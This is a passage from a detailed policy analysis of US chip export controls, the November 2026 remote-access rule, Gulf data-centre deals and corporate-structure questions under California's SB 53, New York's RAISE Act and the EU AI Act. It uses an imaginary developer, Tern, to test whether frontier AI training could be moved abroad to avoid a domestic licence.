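In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) told officials to judge applications for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory. The new policy covers chips exported from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan apparently has to be imported into the country, at a 25 percent tariff, before it can go to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links this arrangement to President Trump's promise to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue.

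On 31 May BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had apparently created a gap when it decided to stop enforcing the framework, and that Chinese AI companies in countries such as Malaysia may have used it to buy advanced chips without export licences. BIS replied that it had only clarified a requirement in place since 2023.

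In June Commerce applied export controls to models themselves, through the letter that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, because the diffusion framework had covered only weights and BIS had long held that using software over a network was not an export. The letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The episode shows how quickly the government can restrict one developer's models when no general rule exists.

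In July a new rule gave the UAE better access to chips. The rule of 19 November then formally ended the framework, including its control on model weights. The November rule also restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

As of December 2026, exporting the most advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent requires a licence, wherever that company is.

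| Destination | Diffusion framework, never enforced | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, Japan | No cap | No export licence needed |
| Poland, Portugal | Capped | No export licence needed |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Capped | Export licence needed, but American-headquartered companies are exempt if the shipments are reported |
| UAE | Capped | Export licence needed, except for the government and approved companies |
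| Saudi Arabia | Capped | Export licence needed |
| China | Normally refused | Export licence needed; case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |

Today's rules are looser than the framework would have been for a company that wants to avoid an AI licence by training abroad. The framework limited how much computing power an American company with universal status could place in other countries. The November rule has no such limit and even gives American companies an advantage over local ones in Malaysia and Brazil. The government has aimed its chip controls at China. If Tern wanted to train in Malaysia next year, it could probably get its chips there more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

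The November rule gives the government a way to pressure host countries. Commerce says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new export licence requirements or a worse position in its export control system. Commerce wrote this threat with Chinese customers in mind, but a future administration could use similar measures against a country that sheltered an American developer.

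### The Gulf campuses

The Gulf is the best test of these controls because its governments have money, energy and plans for very large sites. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt of it is Stargate UAE, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would be similar in size to OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

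Saudi Arabia's main data-centre builder is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain announced a target of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and in November 2025 it added plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

The companies behind the Abu Dhabi campus presented it mainly as a place to serve customers, since about half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of it. American technology companies were to be major tenants. Humain, in Saudi Arabia, also develops its own Arabic models. Chips that serve a model can usually train one as well, so developers may be able to train models at a site presented as a place to serve customers.

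Both projects need American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each Blackwell chip is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so each company could buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than the diffusion framework's basic cap would have allowed for its entire home country. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

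The UAE now has much better terms. BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in effect since 10 July, lets the country's government agencies, as well as listed American AI companies and their Emirati subsidiaries, receive advanced chips without an export licence. State-owned companies don't qualify automatically. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes this as an approval system for specific entities, in which the recipient and every end user must be on the approved list. Everyone else in the country still needs an export licence, though BIS says it intends to look favourably on applications involving the Emirati investment company MGX.

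Two Emirati AI companies are also on the list, with the unusual condition that they must apply again to keep their approval if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. The government is using access to chips to give these foreign developers a strong reason to become American. Opponents of AI licensing worry about the opposite, that American developers will become foreign to escape American rules.

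The 2026 war in Iran made the Gulf a riskier place to build, but it also seems to have helped the UAE get chips. BIS cited the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one of the reasons for the July rule, which gave Saudi Arabia nothing comparable.

### Could a developer train there against Washington's wishes?

Suppose Congress requires a licence for large training runs in the United States, and Tern trains in Abu Dhabi instead. Tern is on the approved list, so its chips don't need an export licence. The July rule controls who may receive chips, but apart from separate bans on uses such as weapons, it doesn't control what an approved company trains on them. Tern would need no further permission, and the chip controls wouldn't help enforce the licensing law unless officials decided to use them that way.

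If the administration objected, it could quickly remove Tern from the list, since export control rules do not require a public comment period. Tern would then stop receiving new chips. It also could not sell its existing chips to an unapproved company in the UAE without an export licence.

The chips Tern had already installed would keep working. A training run at California's threshold could finish within weeks, perhaps before officials had decided what to do. To stop it, the administration would have to threaten Tern's American business or persuade the Emirati government to intervene. The Emirati government would have good reasons to help. It depends on the United States for weapons as well as chips, and by BIS's figures the UAE has over $1 trillion invested there.

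Tern would do worse if it moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi. Its approval depends on being an American company, so it would have to apply as an Emirati one to the US government, whose rules it was trying to avoid.

A developer could therefore complete one or two forbidden training runs in the Gulf, but it could hardly stay at the frontier there for long. If the computing power on sale keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, a company that received no new chips for two years would face competitors buying about six times as much computing power as when its supply stopped.

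Export controls limit training abroad much less if the administration doesn't object to it. A president who disliked the licensing law could approve every chip shipment to Abu Dhabi, and the AI licensing regulator would have no power to stop them. Congress could change this by making compliance with the licensing law a condition for exporting chips to a company's foreign data centres.

### Smuggled chips and Huawei's output

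Chips are also smuggled into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and roughly what xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when tighter controls on weaker chips gave buyers more reason to smuggle. Public allegations account for almost 300,000 of the total. The range is so wide because the rest is an estimate of what journalists and prosecutors missed.

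Smuggled chips are a serious problem for a rule that aims to prevent training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, because 660,000 H100-equivalents could in principle support more than 20 such runs at once. The chips are less of a problem if the aim is to stop a rival from building the world's largest cluster, because they went to many buyers and, even by the top estimate, total only about as much compute as Colossus 2.

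A departing American developer probably could not use the same supply. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so Chinese buyers can find sellers fairly openly. Outside China, a developer would need a host government willing to tolerate the trade and risk American penalties. The developer would also compete with Chinese companies for the same chips.

Huawei is the main alternative to chips under American control, but Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. American controls limit Huawei's most important ways of increasing production, so they affect even chips that American companies don't make. In May 2025 BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, even outside the United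 States.

Four percent is still enough to matter for a compute threshold. If Nvidia produced 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4 percent would be 600,000, which could again support about 20 runs at California's threshold. Chinese developers would probably take nearly all of them. A foreign government that wanted to host a frontier developer without American approval would have to persuade Beijing to give up chips that Chinese companies need.

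## Renting computing power in another country

A developer can train a model abroad by renting chips from a company that already runs a data centre there. Chinese developers have done this, and theirs is the clearest known case of a rule causing frontier training to move to another country.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The article, which also ran in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge. They said training abroad had increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. A data-centre operator in Singapore said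 the companies went abroad because "you need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models."

Neither company responded to the newspaper, and the article doesn't say how many chips they rented or how much of their training had moved. But reports on the supplier's side of the business make the account more credible. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. One Megaspeed unit rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). That is enough to power about 13,000 H100s, which could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over seven months.

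The Chinese companies usually leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. The chips never entered China or belonged to a Chinese company, so Alibaba could use them without anyone needing an American export licence. The government was not enforcing the diffusion framework's caps, which would have limited such data centres.

Some work stayed in China. DeepSeek trained its models there on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans, and Huawei stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help it move to Chinese chips. Chinese companies may not send private data out of the country, so they had to customise models there when using a local client's data. They increasingly used Chinese chips for inference, the work of answering users' requests. They used some of the capacity they rented in Southeast Asia to serve foreign customers rather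 than to train models.

### What the Chinese case shows about licensing

Alibaba and ByteDance moved training abroad because a foreign rule limited their access to chips in China, not because they wanted to avoid safety duties. Training in Malaysia did not free either company from China's rules for generative AI, which depend on where a service is offered.

The case shows that a company can move its training abroad without moving its headquarters or researchers, and can do so within months if another company has already built the data centre. Data centres take years to build, but that alone doesn't show that a training licence couldn't push training abroad, because companies might again use ones that already exist.

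But an American developer would have much less to gain. Alibaba got better chips by going abroad, while an American company would only avoid the licence, and would have to leave the country with most of the world's AI computing power to do so.

It is also hard to say how much of the move the H20 restriction caused. A month later, the administration made renting in Malaysia easier by dropping the diffusion framework. Both companies were trying to sell more cloud services abroad. The two sources spoke of an increase, so some training had probably moved before April.

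### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by a Washington law firm. A customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia receives the results of its calculations, not the chip. BIS took the same view of software used over a network until its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

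Guidance that BIS issued in May 2026 covered chips sent to the foreign units of Chinese companies, but not the renting of computing power. It did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

Congress has considered a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would amend the 2018 law behind American export controls so that BIS could control a foreign person's use of a listed item over a network. BIS would still have to write rules about which chips, customers and amounts of computing power need a licence. The bill is not yet law. *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), still listed it among legislation "on the way" on 4 December. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill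 before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

### The rule of November 2026

The administration went ahead without the Act. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Chris McGuire, a former State Department official whom TechSpot quotes, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department, which must now enforce the rule, had resisted it to the end.

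Wiley explains that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not abolish it. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, and now makes a licence depend partly on who will use them remotely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the legal method is less direct.

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, and computing power provided through an intermediary. Officials will judge each application case by case.

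The rule also covers chips that a data centre received before it had Chinese customers. If a Japanese operator later takes on Alibaba as its first Chinese customer, it may need a licence for that change of use.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance that BIS uses in its other controls. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. That many H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but could complete DeepSeek's V3 run, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. The threshold is therefore far too low for a Chinese company to train a frontier model without exceeding it, but the company could still train smaller models.

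A company might try to rent 700 chips at each of several sites. To prevent this, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and replicate data as a unified whole. Anyone who spread one training run over several sites would probably have to link them this way.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt. This could be a large gap, because Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance runs TikTok, so both have a genuine use for exempt computing power, and the same chips can train a language model. A data-centre operator would have to know what its customer was running to tell the difference.

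The rule separately requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. The exemption for American-headquartered companies depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The table applies the rule to some imaginary cases. Each involves more than 760 H100s.

| Case | Does the November rule require a licence? |
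|---|---|
| A Japanese company imports new chips to rent to Alibaba for training | Yes, although Japan is not one of the five countries |
| A Malaysian company already rents chips to ByteDance for training | Yes, to continue after a 90-day grace period |
| The same company rents its existing chips to ByteDance only to recommend videos | No |
| A Malaysian company imports new chips to rent to a Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the destination |
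| A data centre in Virginia rents its chips to Alibaba | No, because the chips stay in the United States |

Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap.

### Which dates and countries are right?

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, though BIS dated its press release 15 November and filed the text the next day. TechSpot incorrectly wrote on 18 November that the rule had taken effect immediately. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) incorrectly said it would take effect in 90 days, which is the grace period for data centres that already had Chinese customers.

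| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Deadline for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold must have a licence to continue |

Reports also differ on the number of countries. TechSpot's subheading says the rule blocks remote access in five countries, but the remote-access part applies worldwide, as the article later makes clear. The five countries are those where the destination alone now makes a licence necessary. Some accounts mention only four because they focus on Southeast Asia and omit Brazil.

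The February deadline is less severe than it sounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that a data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". An operator with all the chips it needs might accept that risk for a while, but one that hopes to expand could not. Operators may also challenge some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

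### The first effects

Suppliers reacted before the first deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also describe reports that banks have put loans on hold and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Projects there that depend on Chinese customers may be at risk, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

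AIAIAI.FYI reports that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. Its summary credits the figure to SemiAnalysis and links to *No Red Flags*, by Nanos and colleagues. The summary doesn't list the contracts or separate delays from cancellations, and it labels the story as not yet independently confirmed. The figure is easy to confuse with the estimate of at least $11 billion in *No Red Flags*, which is based on public trade statistics for 2026 and excludes chips rented remotely from Malaysian companies.

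Even if accurate, the $12.58 billion figure covers lost or postponed sales and does not measure how much training has returned to China. A postponed project may go ahead once its owner gets a licence or finds other customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models in China and run them abroad, which would reverse much of the pattern the Financial Times described in 2025.

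The American government took about 19 months to respond after the H20 restriction, long enough for several 100-day training runs. It eventually extended its rules to stop the evasion, as the government does in Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's game. A developer that needs only one successful run might not mind being stopped afterwards.

### Could an American or European developer do the same?

If Congress required a licence for large training runs on American soil, Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, could rent chips in Malaysia instead. Renting 29,000 H100s there for 100 days would cost about $140 million, the same as in the United States. Tern would not have to build anything, export any chips or move its headquarters. The November rule would not stop it, because Tern isn't Chinese and the chips would already be in Malaysia.

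The rule may have made this easier, since operators that lose Chinese tenants will want new ones. If the contracts behind the $12.58 billion figure lasted three years and cost $2 per chip per hour, they would cover about 240,000 H100s. Many of those chips may never have reached a data centre, but Tern would need only an eighth of them.

Renting is the cheapest way to avoid a licence that applies only to domestic training. It would do little to help a developer avoid a licence for releasing a model, such as the one in the MONITOR Act. A developer that wanted to stay at the frontier would also struggle to find a million spare chips in one foreign country.

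European developers such as Stability AI already rent computing power abroad, but this doesn't exempt them from the EU AI Act if they sell their models in the EU. A training licence required by a single EU country would be much weaker, because a French developer could rent a data centre in Finland and remain inside the EU's single market.

Congress could prevent such avoidance by requiring every American developer to have a licence, wherever it rents its computers. It could also copy the method of the November rule, under which BIS makes a data centre's supply of American chips depend partly on where its customers have their headquarters. Congress could instead make that supply depend on whether American customers have a licence to train. A Malaysian operator would then have a reason to ask Tern for its licence before renting to it, even though Malaysia had no such requirement.

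### What a cloud provider could tell a regulator

Even in Malaysia, Tern might rent from an American company, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Congress could order these companies to report what they rent out abroad. A provider can also cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, which export controls cannot do.

American officials have already tried to get information from cloud providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained certain large AI models. The Biden administration did not finish the rule before leaving office. The conditions for selling chips to China, which the Federal Register published in January 2026, require the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" against unauthorised remote access. Under the November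 rule, data centres must also look into who owns or controls their customers.

Officials designed these checks to identify foreign or Chinese customers. Tern would pass them all, because a provider would easily confirm that Tern was a Californian company and would have no duty to ask whether it had permission to train.

A licensing law could add that duty. A provider knows who pays for the chips, how many the customer uses and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. If Tern rented 30,000 H100s for 100 days, the maximum would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider could then report, without looking at Tern's data or code, that Tern might have crossed California's threshold.

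It would be harder for the provider to know whether Tern had crossed the threshold. The total would be just over 10²⁶ operations if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, which is typical of a training run. Tern might instead have used the chips to answer customers' questions and done no training at all. Patterns of use would give some indication, since training keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But the provider couldn't tell from power readings what a model could do or whether it was dangerous.

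Tern could also split the run among three providers. If each rented it 10,000 H100s for 100 days, each would calculate a maximum of about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the combined run would exceed it. A regulator could discover this by adding up the three reports, but only if all three providers had to report to it. Splitting the run would slow Tern down and require fast connections between the sites, which the providers might notice.

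Middlemen can also make it harder for a landlord to know who is using its data centre. DayOne, a data-centre owner, rented space in Malaysia to a unit of Megaspeed, which provided remote access to Chinese customers. DayOne might have known its tenant but not the company training the model. ChinaTechNews.com reports that DayOne told lenders in late November that it was ending those contracts, after the United States had put its tenant on a trade blacklist. This suggests that a landlord will drop a customer once officials have named it, but someone has to identify the customer first.

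An American regulator could monitor Tern more easily than BIS can monitor a hidden Chinese customer, because it could question Tern directly. It could require the company to list all its large computing contracts worldwide, and punish it for leaving one out. The EU AI Act already puts the main reporting duty on developers, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, wherever they trained it. Officials could check a developer's reports against cloud providers' records, and use the developer's contracts to find providers that had not reported.

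## Foreign subsidiaries and moves of headquarters

A developer that rents or builds a data centre abroad often sets up a local company to sign the contracts. That company may do little more than pay the electricity bill, or it may employ the engineers, run the training and own the finished weights. In the second case, an American parent company can argue that it did not train the model. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the law defines the developer.

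### Four corporate forms

Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, could divide its work among companies in several ways:

| Form | Who trains the model | Who controls the chips | Who sells the model in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiary | A company in Abu Dhabi that Tern owns | The subsidiary, on Tern's instructions | Tern |
| New foreign parent | Tern, which a Dubai holding company now owns | Tern | Tern |
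| Spin-off | Tern, which then transfers the weights to a separate company | Tern during training, the new company afterwards | The new company |
| Licence from a foreign affiliate | A sister company abroad with the same owners as Tern | The sister company | Tern, which pays the sister company a fee |

Putting the chips in another company's name does not change a developer's duties under the California and New York laws. CSIS notes that both laws place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

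Ownership matters more under the export rules. The November 2026 chip rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States and, according to Morrison Foerster, those whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Tern's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore qualify, but it would probably lose the exemption if Tern came under a parent company in Dubai.

### How three laws define the developer

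The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under the same control, whether directly or through other companies. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for a "large" developer, but being a developer's affiliate doesn't make a company a developer.

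The Californian law sets no percentage threshold for control. The law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors, in which case a start-up with little revenue might count as large because of who funds it. But a small minority stake would be hard to describe as control.

According to Pozza, Scott and White, New York's RAISE Act has used the same definitions of developer and affiliate as California's law since the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also says that a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", but the act still covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's law has no such geographic limit, so a developer that left for Texas, as OpenAI reportedly considered, would still fit its definition, though courts might limit how far California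 could enforce the law.

Under the EU AI Act, the regulated company is the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates' revenue | Counts towards the $500 million test | Counts towards the $500 million test | No revenue test, but the maximum fine depends on turnover |
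| Company that only buys a finished model | Not a developer | Not a developer | Can be the provider if the original developer kept the model out of the EU |
| Company that modifies a model | Later training counts, but whose total it joins is unclear | Same wording as California | Becomes a provider, as a guide, if it uses over a third of the original training computation |

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that the clause applied when the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended text has no such clause. Tern could therefore train a large model in Abu Dhabi, keep it out of New York, and offer New Yorkers only a smaller model distilled from it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The RAISE Act would cover neither model. Under California's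 law, whoever trained the large model would still be a frontier developer.

### A subsidiary in Abu Dhabi

Suppose Tern had $3 billion in revenue last year and sets up Tern Gulf, a wholly owned subsidiary in Abu Dhabi with no revenue. Tern Gulf trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Tern sells the model under its own name in San Francisco, New York and Paris.

Under California's law, Tern Gulf is a frontier developer because it trained the model, and a large one because Tern's revenue counts toward the revenue threshold. Tern is probably a developer too. If its board approved and paid for the run, the state's attorney general could argue that Tern initiated the training. Tern might reply that managers in Abu Dhabi made the decision, and the law doesn't define "initiated". The answer matters because a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation, is easier to collect from a Californian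 company than from one in Abu Dhabi.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Tern's subsidiary, Tern Gulf, could argue that it deployed nothing because its parent isn't a third party, and Tern could argue that it isn't a developer. If a court accepted both arguments, neither company would have to publish the report. Tern Gulf would still have to publish a safety framework, because that duty doesn't depend on deployment.

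New York could avoid much of this dispute by treating the two companies as a group acting in concert. A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement before deploying a model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the developer, so officials would learn that Tern Gulf belongs to Tern. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of Tern's size. The attorney general can seek much larger penalties for breaches of the main safety duties.

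Tern might instead license the model from a sister company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Tern could try to use this exclusion, but the sister company would still be a developer whose model was used in New York.

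In the EU, Tern is the provider because it had the model developed and sells it under its own name. If Tern Gulf prohibited use of the model in the EU and Tern built it into a European product anyway, Tern would be the provider under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

For Tern, the Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $90 million. If Tern Gulf sold the model itself, 3 percent of its own turnover would be less than the Act's alternative figure of €15 million, so the maximum might be €15 million. The Commission could try to count the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases.

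### Foreign parents and spin-offs

A new foreign parent would change little under these three laws, because Tern would still train and sell the model. The parent's revenue would be added to Tern's. A foreign parent could help Tern avoid a law that covered only companies with American headquarters, but it would also expose more of Tern's property to the president's sanctions powers.

A spin-off has a better chance of reducing Tern's duties in California and New York. A company that receives finished weights hasn't trained them. If Tern distributed the new company's shares so widely that nobody controlled both companies, they would not be affiliates either. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company that started on 1 January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not count as large until 2028. If it trained a frontier model in 2027, it would not need a safety framework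 or have to send the state summaries of risks from its internal use of the model, but it would still have to report serious incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

If Tern's founders kept control of both companies, Tern's revenue would count toward the new company's, so the new company would be large as soon as it trained a frontier model. To benefit from the delay, the founders would have to give up control of one company, which is a large sacrifice to avoid duties that mostly involve publishing and reporting.

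The new company might also become a frontier developer sooner than it expected. Both state laws add the computation used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, but neither is clear about whether a new owner must count the original run. If it must, even a small update could make the new owner a frontier developer.

### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending test would avoid some of these questions. Their sample wording covers an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion developing advanced AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company's duties could extend to how it protects research secrets, vets staff and uses models internally.

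They compare frontier AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer could cause serious harm by letting a foreign government steal an important algorithm, even if none of its own models was dangerous. Drug regulators, by contrast, can focus on the drug itself, because what its maker does after it leaves the factory usually doesn't make it more dangerous.

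The main difference for a company considering moving its training abroad is that its spending there could still count toward the threshold. But if Tern split its spending, with $800 million spent by Tern in California and another $800 million by Tern Gulf in Abu Dhabi, neither company alone would reach the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and point to ways that American law already deals with it. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owner, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law sometimes treats closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion attempts to be particularly obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

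Officials would probably notice if Tern split itself up, but they might not be able to prove that the law still covered it. Before they pierce the corporate veil, American courts usually require more than ownership, such as evidence that the owner abused the separation between the companies. It would be safer for the spending test to add together the spending of all companies under common control. Tern's total would then be $1.6 billion, and the state would not have to show that Tern Gulf was a sham.

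Legislators can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could use a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers, then regulate their wider conduct. California's law partly does this by requiring large developers to have internal governance practices and to protect unreleased weights. Neither approach covers a truly independent company that former employees start abroad.

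### Manus

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 and became a Singapore company that summer, laying off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

AFP's *How China block of AI deal could stop ‘Singapore-washing’* says some Chinese companies relocate abroad to find foreign funding and lighter regulation. The law firm O’Melveny says relocating also helps them deal with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions. These motives are broader than avoiding AI safety rules.

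In December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal worth more than $2 billion. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that the deal appeared to take place outside China, since Meta is incorporated in Delaware and the company that operated Manus was in Singapore. Chinese authorities soon began an investigation anyway.

On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission announced that its foreign investment review office had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, considers this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

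The decision was a single sentence and gave no reasons. The law firm Withers links it to growing pressure from the American and Chinese governments for restrictions. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, and concludes that a foreign headquarters will not protect a company whose technology, founders or research came from China.

Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* gives a fuller explanation from Xu Shan of CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Xu mentioned Manus's offshore corporate structure, the growing concentration of its algorithm development and model training in Singapore, and the integration of its core technical team into a foreign company. On this account, the sale worried China more because Manus had moved much more than its registered address.

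China also had influence over the people involved. AFP cites a report that two of Manus's co-founders could not leave China during the review. Singapore's government said in July that the Chinese order had not violated local law, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

Manus then had to find new owners. In June, its early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy it back, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The Business Times' *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder* (2026) reports that by July, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder and the buyers planned to pay at least $2 billion.

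In August, Manus announced it was returning to independent operation. It told some users that it would delete data they had created since Meta bought the company. By September the founders were back in control, but its ownership was still unsettled, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

China didn't stop Manus from moving to Singapore, where the company was still based in September, but it later blocked an American company from buying Manus. The case is therefore better evidence that a government can control what a company does after leaving than that it can prevent the move. The agent Manus made was also far easier to move than a frontier developer's computing power. An American president would have to rely on different powers, mainly over exports and money.

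### New controls on technology and affiliates

Export controls on AI technology could let China intervene earlier, before a company moves, and the government drafted some in October 2026.

If such controls covered transfers between related companies, a Chinese start-up that wanted to move to Singapore, as Manus did, might need permission before sending its technology to its new head office. The start-up could still keep its model in China and sell access to customers abroad if the controls did not cover remote access.

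The United States also has a rule about corporate ownership, but is not currently applying it. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports to foreign companies on several lists. A listed company could often avoid these restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on a list, so in September 2025 the bureau extended them to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

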